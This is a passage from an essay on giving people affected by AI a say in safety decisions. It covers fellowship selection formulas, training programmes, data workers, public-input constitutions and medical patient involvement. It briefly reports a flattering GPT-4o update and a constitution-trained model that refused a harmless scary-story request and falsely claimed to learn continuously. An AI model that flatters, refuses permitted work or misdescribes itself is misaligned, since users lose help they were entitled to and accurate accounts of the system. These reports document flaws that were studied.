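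Hiring people for their exposure to the harms would probably have made the most difference in face analysis, where a few minutes of testing could have exposed the fault. It would have done nothing about nudification apps and little about the police database. For the flattering update to GPT-4o, letting the testers delay the release until someone had investigated their concern would have been more useful. A tester who had lost a child might have voiced that concern more forcefully, but OpenAI could have overruled her too.

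Overruling a warning isn't always a mistake, however. Suppose employees raise 200 concerns about a new model and five later prove serious. A company that acted on all 200 might never release anything, but if it overruled some and a disaster followed, reporters would find the memo that had predicted it. Judging whether the company ignores warnings too readily would also require knowing what happened to the other warnings. OpenAI has published its account of one bad decision, but not how often its testers' impressions turned out to be wrong.

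### What famous cases leave out

Well-known cases overstate how often companies miss harms, because a fault that an engineer fixes before release leads to no lawsuit or news story. These cases probably also overstate the role of affected people, since a mother who has lost her son makes a more compelling story than a statistician. Five cases chosen for their prominence therefore can't show how often affected people are the first to notice a harm.

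The cases also provide little evidence about warnings inside companies. Staff concerns usually become public through a leak, a lawsuit or a company's own account. No such record exists for Face++ or the health-care algorithm, perhaps because nobody inside the companies had noticed the harms, or because any concerns stayed private.

The table can't include harms that nobody has noticed. These may be the most important ones for the argument, and they are likely to resemble the health-care case, where victims can't see the harm. Obermeyer and colleagues found that harm because one hospital's data included the algorithm's scores alongside the patients' illnesses. If the hospital had refused to share the data, the algorithm might have kept passing over the same patients, and it would not be in the table.

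## How does training people differ from giving them a say?

Skilling means training people to qualify for existing roles in AI safety. Integration means giving affected people a part in deciding which harms count, what a team tests and what a company releases. Some expert testers felt that OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o was slightly off, but they couldn't block its release, and more training wouldn't have changed that.

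Training people and giving them a say can each happen without the other. Suppose a Hausa speaker from Kano learns interpretability on a fellowship and joins an AI company. If nobody there asks her which medical questions to test in Hausa, she has new skills but no more say over Hausa speakers' safety. Suppose another company lets five benefit claimants delay the release of a benefits chatbot until the company fixes the errors they consider most serious. They have a say in when the chatbot is released, even though none of them can program.

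Training can also be the wrong remedy. In the 1960s, planners in Denver saw that local shopkeepers were overcharging poor residents and concluded that the residents "badly needed consumer education". The residents pointed out that the shopkeepers also gave them credit and advice, and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The planners and residents agreed to drop the education programme and set up credit institutions instead.

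### Five checks on who has power

The Denver story comes from *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), which is still the usual starting point for judging whether people have a real say. Sherry Arnstein was writing mainly about Model Cities, a US programme to rebuild poor neighbourhoods. She arranged eight kinds of participation as the rungs of a ladder. She calls the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, non-participation. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, people can speak but officials still decide. The top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give people a growing share of the decision.

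In her example of therapy, training takes the place of accountability. A hospital doctor in Pennsylvania told a father to take his seriously ill baby home and feed it sugar water, and the baby died that afternoon. The father complained to the board of the local anti-poverty agency. The board invited him to child-care sessions for parents but didn't investigate the hospital.

Arnstein also warns that officials can hire poor people at any rung of her ladder, and may do so either for their skills and insights or to keep them quiet. Some mayors boasted in private that they had hired militant Black leaders to muzzle them. So it is hard to tell from an AI company's staff list who has influence there.

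Writers who apply the ladder to AI mostly place current practice low on it. *The Right to AI* (2025) places users no higher than informing or consultation. *The urban right to AI* (2026) counts user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports as tokenism when they come without enforceable rights. *Power to the People?* (2022) warns that participation can hide unequal power and make it easier to keep extracting value from people.

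However, a single rung can leave out a lot. A person might have good pay but no information, or full information but no vote. Breaking the ladder into five questions avoids this problem. The table gives the answers for Philadelphia, where residents won one of the better deals in Model Cities, and lists possible questions for an AI company.

| Check | Philadelphia's residents | What to ask an AI company |
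|---|---|---|
| Who sets the agenda? | Could start plans of their own | Can affected people add a harm to the test plan, or only judge outputs? |
| Who sees the information? | Could attend all planning meetings and review the city's plans | Do they see test results, complaints and known faults? |
| Who is paid? | Leaders received $7 a meeting, and the group had over $20,000 a month for staff and other costs | Do they receive a fee, and a budget for their own experts? |
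| Whose view binds? | Held 5 of 11 seats on the policy committee | Must the company act on their view, or only hear it? |
| Who can stop a release? | No plan went to the city council until they had reviewed it and settled any differences | Can they delay a release, and who can overrule them? |

The residents held five of the eleven seats, so they could have lost every vote. Their power came from the requirement that the city negotiate with them before a plan could move forward, though the elected city council kept the final veto.

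Scoring high on all five checks isn't always desirable. Arnstein lists arguments against community control, including higher costs, conflict with professional standards and the risk that opportunists within the group will take over. An AI system also affects many groups, and if Hausa speakers, parents and police forces could each block a release, a company might never satisfy all of them.

### How a training route works

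MATS, the fellowship that places newcomers with experienced researchers, published an unusually detailed account of how it chose its summer 2026 cohort. About 2,200 people applied, and 1,683 of them chose the empirical track, which covers experiments on AI systems. A language model graded their materials and gave each person a score:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

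Technical execution is weighted 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. Before the research score enters the formula, MATS adjusts it for how closely the applicant's experience matches the projects they applied for, multiplying it by 1 for "direct" experience, 0.85 for "adjacent" and 0.60 for "distant".

Take an applicant with 0.8 for research, 0.7 for technical execution and 0.6 for soft skills. (The real scores run from 0 to 4, but a scale from 0 to 1 makes the arithmetic easier.)

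| Experience | Research score | After the multiplier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.735 |
| Adjacent | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.675 |
| Distant | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.575 |
| Distant | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.635 |

Even with a perfect research score, the distant applicant would reach a total of only 0.635. An applicant with direct experience and the same other scores would reach that total with a research score of 0.6.

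"Distant" here means far from what the mentors study. A sociologist who had spent ten years investigating errors in welfare software would probably count as distant from an interpretability project. If a mentor offered a project on welfare software, she would count as direct and the interpretability researcher as distant. The multiplier therefore makes the choice of newcomers depend on the mentors' agenda. The formula also has no term for exposure to harm, so having depended on such software would not help her unless it showed up as research skill.

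The programme uses the multiplier to select for fit by discounting research skill that doesn't match the chosen projects, which makes sense if mentors need people who can be productive within a few months. According to MATS's *Are the composite weights right?*, staff chose the weights by judgement and tested them against data only afterwards. The test used 480 applicants who had reached the mentors, 65 of whom were ranked by at least one mentor as someone they would take. The analysts tried other multipliers, but none predicted the mentors' choices much better, so they saw no reason to change the existing ones.

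But agreeing with mentors is a limited test, because it can't show that the mentors chose the best people. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that the score had almost no correlation (0.05) with performance on a separate work test designed by Anthropic. Only 87 people took that test and all had already done well in the selection, which makes any correlation hard to detect. MATS (2026) found that in three earlier cohorts, information from applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. A standard coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them afterwards. A reference from an AI safety organisation predicted selection better than any other type of reference, and newcomers from outside the field's networks are less likely to have one.

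The score nevertheless had a large effect on who reached the mentors. According to figures in MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, mentors ranked 29% of the applicants who were in the top fifth by score and about 2% of those in the bottom three-fifths.

Three special routes let people past the score, as MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes:

- Fourteen people got through because they were in the top 10% on the coding test. Mentors ranked five of them, compared with none of the fourteen lowest scorers who had advanced in the normal way.
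- Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, selects and trains people through a process of his own. Mentors ranked 8 of the 14 trainees who had failed the main screen.
- A language model recommended some applicants for particular projects. Outside Nanda's project, mentors ranked 13 of the 118 people who advanced this way.

These groups are small, but the results suggest that the score misses some people whom mentors want. None of the routes is for people who know a harm from experience. MATS could add one, for example by letting a benefits advice charity nominate ten applicants, and then count how many the mentors ranked. If the mentors ranked none, MATS would still need to find out whether the nominees were weak or their knowledge was not relevant to the available projects.

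Outsiders can get into the programme. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS says it looks for talent that "traditional pipelines might overlook" and welcomes technical researchers with no machine-learning experience. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes an applicant who had no such experience and hadn't attended a top university. Eight of the nine projects rejected the applicant, and the ninth accepted.

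The fellowship does well on pay. MATS offers the January cohort a $19,200 stipend, free housing and food, and paid travel, so a person without savings could accept a place. This is better than in much of US technology policy, a neighbouring field. Public Knowledge's *Diversity in Early Career Tech Policy Roles* (2026) reports that paid internships are now the main way into that field, but that money still limits who can take part. On the other checks, a fellow has little power. Mentors largely set the topic, and nothing in the arrangement gives a fellow a say over what the mentors' employers release.

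### Programmes for groups the field has missed

Black in AI Safety and Ethics (BASE) is building a training route for Black researchers around the world. Its first fellowship was a 12-week, part-time remote programme that ran from April to July 2026, according to Opportunity Desk. In its funding pitch, BASE aimed for 20 to 40 fellows, who would spend four weeks on training and eight on a mentored research project. BASE has since invited applications for an autumn round, according to Opportunities for Youth's *BASE Fellows Fall 2026* (2026).

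A separate technical course is meant for people with relevant skills who lack money, computing power or the right education. BASE's *Creating a Stronger Pipeline into Technical AI Safety Research* describes 12 weeks of online training for 20 people and plans for a 16-week version for another 20. A cohort of 20 to 40 would be only 1% or 2% of the people expected to finish safety fellowships in 2026.

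BASE's statistical argument is that current safety teams have similar backgrounds and so risk "correlated errors" when they try to foresee threats, and that researchers from the Black community would make different errors. Page's theorem uses the same reasoning. But BASE planned to train its fellows on materials from ARENA and BlueDot, two courses that many other newcomers to AI safety also take. If fellows learn which threats matter from the same readings, their errors may become correlated with those of other researchers. BASE could check this by asking its fellows to list the ten most serious threats before and after the training, and comparing their lists with those of fellows elsewhere.

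BASE also sets its own agenda, which people can't do when they join someone else's programme. Its mission includes preventing the "gradual disempowerment of the Black diaspora", a topic that a typical mentor might never offer. An organisation like this could in time bargain with companies as the Philadelphia residents did with their city, but so far BASE mainly helps people get into existing programmes such as MATS.

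AI Safety South Africa has led a fellowship in cooperative AI with the University of Cape Town and other partners. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, the foundation provided funding and oversaw the research, two other funders contributed money, and a US company supplied computing power. The work happened in South Africa under local leadership, but its subject was the one its main funder exists to promote. An African fellowship that started from harms its fellows had seen might have chosen lending apps or advice in Hausa instead, though it might also have struggled to find a funder.

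Training does lead to jobs, at least at MATS, the best-known programme. MATS reports that 75% of people who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. It is too early to tell whether BASE's training leads to jobs, because its first fellowship ended in July.

In a survey from the third quarter of 2025, former MATS fellows most often said the programme had helped them by improving their research or technical skill, with 32 mentions. But three answers about standing and contacts had 75 mentions in total: 30 for a stronger CV, 24 for professional connections and 21 for a mentor's reference. The survey was voluntary, and MATS expects that successful alumni were more likely to answer. If the pattern is right, a free online course with equally good teaching would give people outside the field's networks less than half of what a fellowship offers.

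### Who stays

Training does little for a team if the people it brings in soon leave. Brown, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Attrition of Workers with Minoritized Identities on AI Teams*, interviewed about 40 people to find out why members of minorities leave AI teams. Some interviewees belonged to minorities, while others managed AI teams or ran diversity programmes. The study came from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil-society groups, and covered AI in general rather than AI safety.

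People most often said they left because of a "toxic" environment, too little room to grow in their careers, or a lack of support from the organisation. Women in particular described prejudice. One worker said that colleagues kept asking whether she was "technical" or called her "just the program manager". Those who had stayed often credited a manager. One worker's manager, for example, sent her a supportive message after others had talked over her in a meeting. Partnership on AI's *After the Offer* also reports that the work of making teams more inclusive fell mainly on minority workers, who usually got no professional reward for it.

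The interviews can't show how common any of this is. The researchers recruited through the Partnership's network, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, and people with bad experiences may have been more eager to talk. The study also had no comparison group of white men, who leave toxic teams too.

Modest differences in leaving rates can undo a lot of recruitment. Suppose women are 30% of a field's new staff every year. If women and men leave at the same rate, women will eventually be 30% of the field. If 10% of men and 15% of women leave each year, women's share will settle at about 22%. Nobody seems to have published leaving rates for AI safety workers, but a ratio of that size has occurred at Google. Partnership on AI notes that Google's 2021 figure for departures of Black women was 146, up from 110, on a scale where 100 is roughly the company average.

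Some people leave because they have expertise but no say. Brown and colleagues mention Timnit Gebru, who carried out the face analysis audit with Buolamwini and by 2020 was helping to lead Google's AI ethics team. She lost that job after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Google said she had resigned, and she said Google had fired her. She was among the most skilled and senior people in her field, but she couldn't decide whether her own paper would be published under Google's name.

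People working in AI safety have since complained about their treatment at work too. On 25 October 2026, Lorenz and two colleagues asked people in the field to report sexual harassment, workplace harassment and discrimination in confidential calls (*Discrimination in AI safety*, 2026). The three work in AI safety and the wider effective altruism movement, and say they have heard many first-hand accounts of organisations mishandling complaints. They want to use the reports to persuade funders to require minimum standards from the organisations they support.

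This call for reports won't show how common harassment is, even if it draws a hundred, because the people who come forward won't be a random sample. The reports could show what kinds of incident happen and where complaints get stuck, which may be enough for writing better rules. Estimating how common harassment is would require a survey of a representative group of current and former safety workers.

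The organisers' strategy would also change who decides. An employee who complains to her employer depends on its goodwill, but a funder could enforce minimum standards by making them a condition of its grants.

### Safety work without a say

Data workers label text and images or moderate content. Unlike the Hausa speaker with a fellowship, they already do safety work, and it can hurt them, but they rarely decide anything.

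In January 2023 the magazine *Time* reported that workers in Nairobi, Kenya, had read and labelled passages describing child sexual abuse, murder and torture so that OpenAI could build a filter to keep such text from ChatGPT's users. Their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, paid them about $1.32 to $2 an hour after tax.

That harm comes from making a safeguard, so workers can't learn how the finished product fails from the harm alone. Many of them have useful knowledge for other reasons. A moderator in Nairobi may see a new insult for a neighbouring ethnic group fifty times in a week before anyone at the company's headquarters has heard of it.

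Most arrangements for data work give workers no way to act on that knowledge. The client usually writes the categories, so workers can call a post "hateful" or "not hateful" but can't add a category. They see one item at a time and don't learn how the finished filter performs. When they disagree with one another, a majority vote often settles the label. They can't delay a release, and few would know when one was due. Better pay alone wouldn't change this. Companies pay doctors and lawyers far more to grade chatbot answers, and those graders generally follow the company's instructions too.

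A company could give data workers a say without training them for new jobs. It could let them mark an instruction as wrong and promise a written answer within a week. It could show them which of their warnings later proved right. Workers could also elect someone to attend the meeting where managers decide whether to approve a release, with the power to delay the release for a few days if a serious warning was still unanswered.

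Companies may not offer people a say unprompted. Of the first 75 cities in the Model Cities programme, Arnstein counted about 15 that had shared significant power with residents. In all but one of those, residents had forced the city to share it by making angry demands. In May 2023, more than 150 African data workers and moderators met in Nairobi and voted to form a union. A union can bargain over what its members label and who hears their warnings, as well as pay.

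### Why people need expertise to be heard

The argument for training people is that having a say does little for those who can't follow the discussion. Arnstein, who wanted to redistribute power, gives some of the best evidence for this. At a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, elected residents discussed where to put six playgrounds for small children. Their neighbourhood was half Black and half white, but the city had proposed four playgrounds for the white district and two for the Black one. When Black representatives objected, an official gave a long technical answer about land costs and available property. Most of the residents didn't understand it, but they approved the plan. Federal observers at the meeting could see that fairer options existed within the budget.

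People also need to know what they could ask for. Surveys found that poor mothers most wanted playgrounds, but most of the women had answered without knowing their options. Arnstein suspects they would have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible. Similarly, a company might tell a panel of Hausa speakers that its chatbot can refuse fewer of their harmless questions only by becoming less strict in every language. If nobody on the panel knew that the company could set a separate limit for each language, they might accept a bad tradeoff that could have been avoided. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) finds that taking part in decisions about AI depends heavily on how well informed people are.

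Expertise also makes others take a person more seriously. Neither Buolamwini nor the residents of Flint could prove their case until they had measurements. Engineers should believe witnesses without requiring a credential, as Fricker would insist, but someone who wants a fault fixed soon may do better to get the credential than to wait for engineers to change. People also keep their skills when they leave an organization. After leaving Google, Gebru founded her own research institute, where the company has no say over what she publishes.

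Affected people don't all have to become experts, though. Arnstein found that partnerships worked best when residents had the money to hire their own technicians, lawyers and organisers, and could fire them. Philadelphia's $20,000 a month would be worth about $180,000 today, enough to employ several engineers. A group of benefit claimants with a tenth of that could pay someone to read a company's test results and explain what the company had left out.

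People who come through programmes such as BASE would be obvious candidates for that job. The arrangement would also partly address Táíwò's worry that the person who gets to take part in decisions has had an easier life than those she is supposed to speak for. A claimants' adviser might never have claimed a benefit, but the claimants could replace her if she stopped listening, which they can't do with an engineer the company hired for her background.

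## What happens when affected people take part in safety decisions?

Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each asked people outside the company to help write rules for chatbots. Medical researchers have involved patients for much longer and have measured the results better. In both fields, one can check what the participants changed.

### A constitution by a thousand Americans

Anthropic trained its early Claude models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive." During training, a model judged which of two answers fitted a principle better, and these judgements shaped its later behaviour. A small group of developers compiled the list, drawing on sources such as the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked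 1,002 US adults to write a replacement. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes what happened.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. Each had to cast at least 30 votes (agree, disagree or pass) before adding a statement. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and demands that a constitution couldn't meet, such as having the AI report illegal activity. That left 275 statements.

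Software then divided the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, one of 708 people and one of 386. (These add up to more than 1,002, which the paper doesn't explain.) Each statement received a score:

score = share of group A that agreed × share of group B that agreed

If 90% of one group and 85% of the other supported a statement, it would score 0.765 and pass the cut-off of 0.723. If 95% of the larger group but only 40% of the smaller one supported it, it would score 0.38 and fail, even though about three-quarters of all participants wanted it. The researchers set the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. After merging similar statements, they had 75 principles.

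About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on presenting all sides of a question. It also wanted the chatbot to be accessible and adaptable for people with disabilities, which Anthropic's constitution didn't specifically mention.

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. The two models scored almost the same in mathematics and language. Human raters found them about equally helpful but slightly preferred the model trained on Anthropic's constitution for harmlessness. The gap was 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons.

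Some principles had effects that their supporters probably didn't intend. One called for the "least scary" response, and the model refused a user's request for a scary story about death. Another favoured responses that indicated "learning from mistakes". When asked whether it could learn new things, the public's model answered that it learned continuously, while the other model correctly answered that it didn't. These are single examples, but participants couldn't correct such problems because they never saw how a model behaved under their rules. Huang and colleagues suggest showing people examples of model behaviour in future.

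The lower bias scores show that the content of a constitution matters, but they don't show that the public had to write it. Anthropic's staff could have written a principle about disability, although they apparently hadn't thought to. Outsiders did change the rules for a commercial product in a small but clear way. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on disability rights from this experiment.

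The experiment didn't directly measure whether the model obeyed the rules. In February 2025, *C3AI* noted that researchers had yet to investigate how far a model trained this way follows any specific principle in its constitution. Without such a check, participants can see that a company has accepted their words but can't tell whether it has done what they asked.

### Who gets outvoted

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) says the experiment points towards a more democratic way of training AI, but warns that it involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring method gives some protection against this, because a statement needs support in both groups. But the groups are based on voting patterns, so a minority spread across both cannot block a statement on its own.

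Suppose that 50 participants have lost benefits because of faulty software, and they all reject a statement that 95% of the other participants support. If the 50 are split evenly between the two groups, the statement still scores about 0.81 and passes easily. Their opposition lowers the score by less than a tenth, however good their reasons are.

The sample probably also included too few people with high exposure to some harms. The organisers screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, after a pilot without this filter produced poor data. Only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter probably kept out some benefit claimants and others who face automated decisions without using a chatbot. The organisers also couldn't balance the sample by race with the survey company's tools. They did not compare the votes of different demographic groups, for privacy reasons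 and to avoid claiming to speak for particular groups.

A representative sample may not protect the people most affected, as the public's constitution shows. The researchers had supplied 21 example statements to start the voting, including one that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, but the final list, based on the votes of a thousand American adults, included nothing equivalent. It also had no principles about avoiding harm or offence to people from non-Western or less wealthy backgrounds, while the list written by Anthropic's staff had four. On paper, the staff's list offered more protection to someone like a Hausa speaker in Kano.

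Google DeepMind's STELA project, which Stevie Bergman and colleagues published in 2024, instead recruited participants from four underrepresented groups in the United States: women, and Latino, African American and Southeast Asian people. The participants discussed actual chatbot answers, and the researchers drew rules from what they said. This avoids two weaknesses of the Polis vote, since people could respond to concrete behaviour and explain their reasons to one another.

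But the STELA researchers didn't train a model on the rules, so their study can't show whether the discussions would have made a chatbot safer. There also seems to be no public record of Google using the rules in a product. Anthropic's experiment involved a less suitable group but went further towards changing a model.

### What OpenAI did with public input

OpenAI began in May 2023 by offering outside teams ten grants of $100,000 each to experiment with democratic ways of setting rules for AI (*Democratic inputs to AI*, 2023). Nearly 1,000 teams applied. The winners developed methods such as video discussions, public audits of AI models and a voting system that let people show how strongly they felt.

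OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) summarises the grant teams' results, which give some grounds for optimism about agreement. One team produced guidelines that each had the support of over 72% of Democrats, Republicans and independents, even on vaccine information. But each of its sessions included a few people who strongly opposed letting chatbots refuse certain questions at all. Other teams found that opinions often changed, sometimes from one day to the next, so a single vote may soon be out of date.

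Recruitment was a bigger problem. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and most struggled to reach people with little internet access. The Philippine news organisation Rappler held discussions in person as well as online, but speech-recognition software had trouble transcribing Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon. The tools meant to help a company consult people may therefore work worst for speakers of languages that its safeguards also cover poorly.

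Volunteers can help a company discover faults even if they are unrepresentative, as critics of participation often object. One maid on a tied visa can point out that a chatbot's advice could get her deported, whether or not she is typical of other maids, and the company can then check the advice. The company needs a better sample to learn how common the problem is or how to balance it against other goals. Representativeness also matters a great deal if the company claims that its rules reflect what the public wants.

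In January 2024 OpenAI announced a Collective Alignment team to build public input into its models. VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR* reported that the team had two members and was looking for two more. The team's main public result, *Collective alignment* (2025), came nineteen months later. The team surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English, though they could explain their choices in their own languages.

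Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts about sensitive subjects. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, its public rules for how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that some of that agreement may have come from the model's earlier training on human preferences rather than from the Spec.

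Disagreements mattered more, because they led to proposed changes. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) describes what happened to three of the participants' preferences:

| What participants favoured | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Clarified that its models could write this |
| Political content tailored to particular audiences | Kept its restrictions, citing the risk of large-scale targeting |
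| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred the change for more research and product work |

OpenAI had good reasons not to follow every preference. Participants judged individual answers and were not asked to weigh one principle against another. A person might reasonably like a well-tailored campaign message without considering what would happen if someone sent ten million of them. Voters are the people most exposed to that harm, and many of them may never have used ChatGPT, so following the survey might have made them less safe.

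But OpenAI still made the important decisions in the survey. It chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and reviewed the proposals internally, and it didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. The company also made its own decisions about offering erotica. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that verified adults would be able to get it from December, and the company later postponed the launch.

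OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that feedback forms, public criticism and efforts to gather democratic input have led to many changes to the Spec, but it doesn't say how many came from each. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and staff from across the company approve the final version. Participants' views were therefore no more binding in 2026 than when the grants began.

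### Obstacles inside companies

Interviews that predate these projects help explain why companies prefer to make the decision themselves. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with nine people at AI companies and three outside experts, held between September 2022 and January 2023. Most had volunteered because they knew about public participation, but few could describe much of it at their own companies. When companies did consult outsiders, they usually chose specialists rather than members of the public.

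One obstacle was that building a relationship with a community takes time and money, which a company has to invest before it needs anything from the people there. Staff often had no training in this work, no one was clearly responsible for it, and their employers didn't reward it. One interviewee wanted to do more but thought that making language models truthful would take priority. Publishing the results could also embarrass the company or help its competitors.

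General-purpose models made participation harder still, because it was less clear whom to invite. A company that has built a benefits chatbot knows to talk to claimants, but one whose model can write poems, diagnose a rash or draft a legal complaint could invite almost anyone. One interviewee recalled gathering members of the public to discuss the benefits and harms of AI models in general. The discussion lacked focus, and the company didn't find it useful. Starting with a particular use, such as medical advice in Hausa, would give participants something definite to judge.

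In the most troubling account, someone at a large company was told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. In cases like this, the company has already made its decision and wants people to approve it. Mona Sloane and colleagues call this "participation-washing". They warn that a company can use consultation to improve its image while taking people's labour without recognising it as work or paying fairly for it.

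Companies may be able to fix this while still consulting people. Groves and colleagues found that many practitioners already worried about exploiting participants, and that some held back from involving people more deeply because they didn't think they could do it well. Their caution is understandable, but it leaves the company's staff to decide alone. A company could instead pay participants for their time, say in advance which decisions are still open, and publish what they asked for alongside what it did. Publishing the first answer would make it much harder for the company to keep asking until someone gave the answer it wanted.

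Paying participants wouldn't by itself give them any influence over the rules. In 2023, Fernando Delgado and colleagues reviewed published projects and interviewed twelve researchers and practitioners. They found that most participation in AI design consisted of consulting people rather than sharing decisions with them.

### Experts on well-being

In October 2025, after parents had sued over chatbots' effects on their children, OpenAI announced an eight-member Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. Most members were researchers in psychology, psychiatry, child development or how people use technology. None was appointed as a teenage user, a bereaved parent or a person whom a chatbot had drawn into delusions. OpenAI said it remained responsible for its own decisions, so the council's advice doesn't bind it.

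OpenAI said that several of these experts had advised it before it formed the council and had helped shape its parental controls and the messages that tell parents when a teenager may be in distress. A psychiatrist who knows the research on suicide prevention can assess whether an alert might make a crisis worse, which losing a child doesn't teach a parent to do. But a parent might ask what happens when an alert arrives at three in the morning or goes to someone the teenager fears. The council could hear from both specialists and parents, since they contribute different knowledge.

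In 2024 Snap, whose messaging app includes a chatbot, selected 18 teenagers for a US council on digital well-being. It has since set up similar councils in Europe and Australia. Members discuss life online with the company and promote online safety in their schools and communities. The councils let exposed people advise Snap but give them no power to stop a feature. Both Snap and OpenAI, whose council has more expertise but less direct experience, can ignore the advice they receive.

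### What patients changed in medicine

Two of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed suggested that AI companies could learn from the US process for approving medical devices, which involves patients. Medicine provides better evidence than AI about what happens when affected people take part, and in its best-known case, patients got involved without being invited.

In the 1980s, people with AIDS in the United States objected to the way researchers tested new drugs. Some trials barred participants from taking medicines that protected them against other infections. Many patients joined because a trial was their only chance of getting treatment, yet half might receive a placebo. *Impure Science*, a 1996 history by the sociologist Steven Epstein, describes how some participants had their pills analysed to find out what they were taking, and others shared pills so that everyone would get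 at least some of the drug. Even trials that looked rigorous on paper depended on participants following rules they had strong reasons to break.

AIDS activists taught themselves immunology and statistics, and argued that drug trials would give better answers if researchers admitted a wider range of patients and let them take other medicines. Several leading statisticians agreed. The activists also protested outside the Food and Drug Administration in 1988 and the National Institutes of Health in 1990, and won voting seats on committees that planned government-funded trials. Researchers relaxed some restrictions, and patients who couldn't join a trial gained access to some experimental drugs.

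This case supports the knowledge version of the argument, because patients knew how people in trials actually behaved, and this exposed a flaw in the method. Expertise and power also mattered, since the pill-sharing and protests would not have led to a redesigned trial without people who could discuss sample sizes.

Exposure also had disadvantages. Patients who might die within a year wanted drugs quickly, but fast approvals could leave doctors unsure which treatments worked. In 1993 a large British and French trial found that starting the drug AZT early did not help people live longer. The following year, activists in the Treatment Action Group urged regulators to wait for a larger trial before approving a new drug, which infuriated other activists. Epstein also describes tensions over who spoke for patients. The activists with the most scientific influence were mostly educated, white gay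 men, while women and poorer patients had different needs.

Activists later gained a say over which treatments researchers tested, but in much of medicine patients' priorities still differ from researchers'. In 2000, Deborah Tallon and colleagues found that over 80% of randomised trials on osteoarthritis of the knee evaluated drugs, but only 9% of patients wanted more research on drugs. In 2015, Sally Crowe and colleagues compared the treatments that British patients and clinicians had jointly chosen as priorities with those that researchers were testing. Drugs made up 18% of the treatments on the priority lists, 37% of those in non-commercial trials and 86% of those in commercial trials.

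Money probably explains much of this difference, because a company can patent a drug more easily than an exercise programme. Patients can help improve a drug trial's design and still not get funding for the exercise trial they would have preferred. Similarly, an AI company could decide which harm a benchmark will measure and only then invite affected people to improve it.

The clearest numerical evidence is on recruitment to clinical trials. In 2018 Joanna Crocker and colleagues reviewed studies of whether involving patients or the public in planning a trial led more people to join it. Combining 19 studies, they found an odds ratio of 1.16 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.34), where 1 would mean no effect. The table converts their results into enrolment rates for a trial that 10% of eligible people would otherwise join.

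| Who was involved | Odds ratio | Enrolment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any patients or members of the public | 1.16 | 11.4% |
| People with experience of the condition | 3.14 | 25.9% |
| Only people without that experience | 1.07 | 10.6% |

The large difference between the last two rows is what we would expect if the argument about exposure were right. But the comparison was exploratory, and the studies differed in other ways. Even the overall effect was barely statistically significant, and other changes made at the same time may have contributed to it. There were too few studies to tell whether involving patients kept people from dropping out.

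### From patients to people affected by AI

The most useful lesson from medicine is that people can improve a plan when they know how others like them will behave. A former benefit claimant may know that people will type questions on a borrowed phone, not mention a partner who stays some nights, or give up if the chatbot asks for a document they don't have. Engineers can use this to design better tests, even if the claimant has never seen the model's code.

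AIDS activists also had leverage that most people affected by AI lack. Researchers needed patients to join a trial and follow its rules, so patients could damage the trial by refusing. A company can train and sell fraud-detection software without the cooperation of the people the software will wrongly accuse. Annotators have more leverage because companies need their work, and so do users, who can leave a product in large numbers. But claimants have no such power over software that a government has bought.

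Consent differs too. Patients can refuse to join a trial and usually still get ordinary treatment, but people generally can't opt out when a police force searches a database or a welfare office scores their claims. This difference strengthens the legitimacy version of the argument, but not the knowledge version.

Measuring the benefit is also harder in AI. Every trial counts how many people enrol, so Crocker and colleagues could combine results from different diseases. AI companies have no standard measure of what participants contribute. They could start by recording how many previously unknown faults participants found, how many of those the company fixed before release, and how many a paid group of outsiders found with the same time and money. If ten companies did this, they would soon provide better evidence than any current AI project.

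### The case against democratising AI

In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich gives five objections to the aim of involving more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that many of these decisions don't need democratic approval to be legitimate, and that participation duplicates what existing institutions do, uses up scarce resources, creates moral blind spots of its own, and is the wrong response to injustice.

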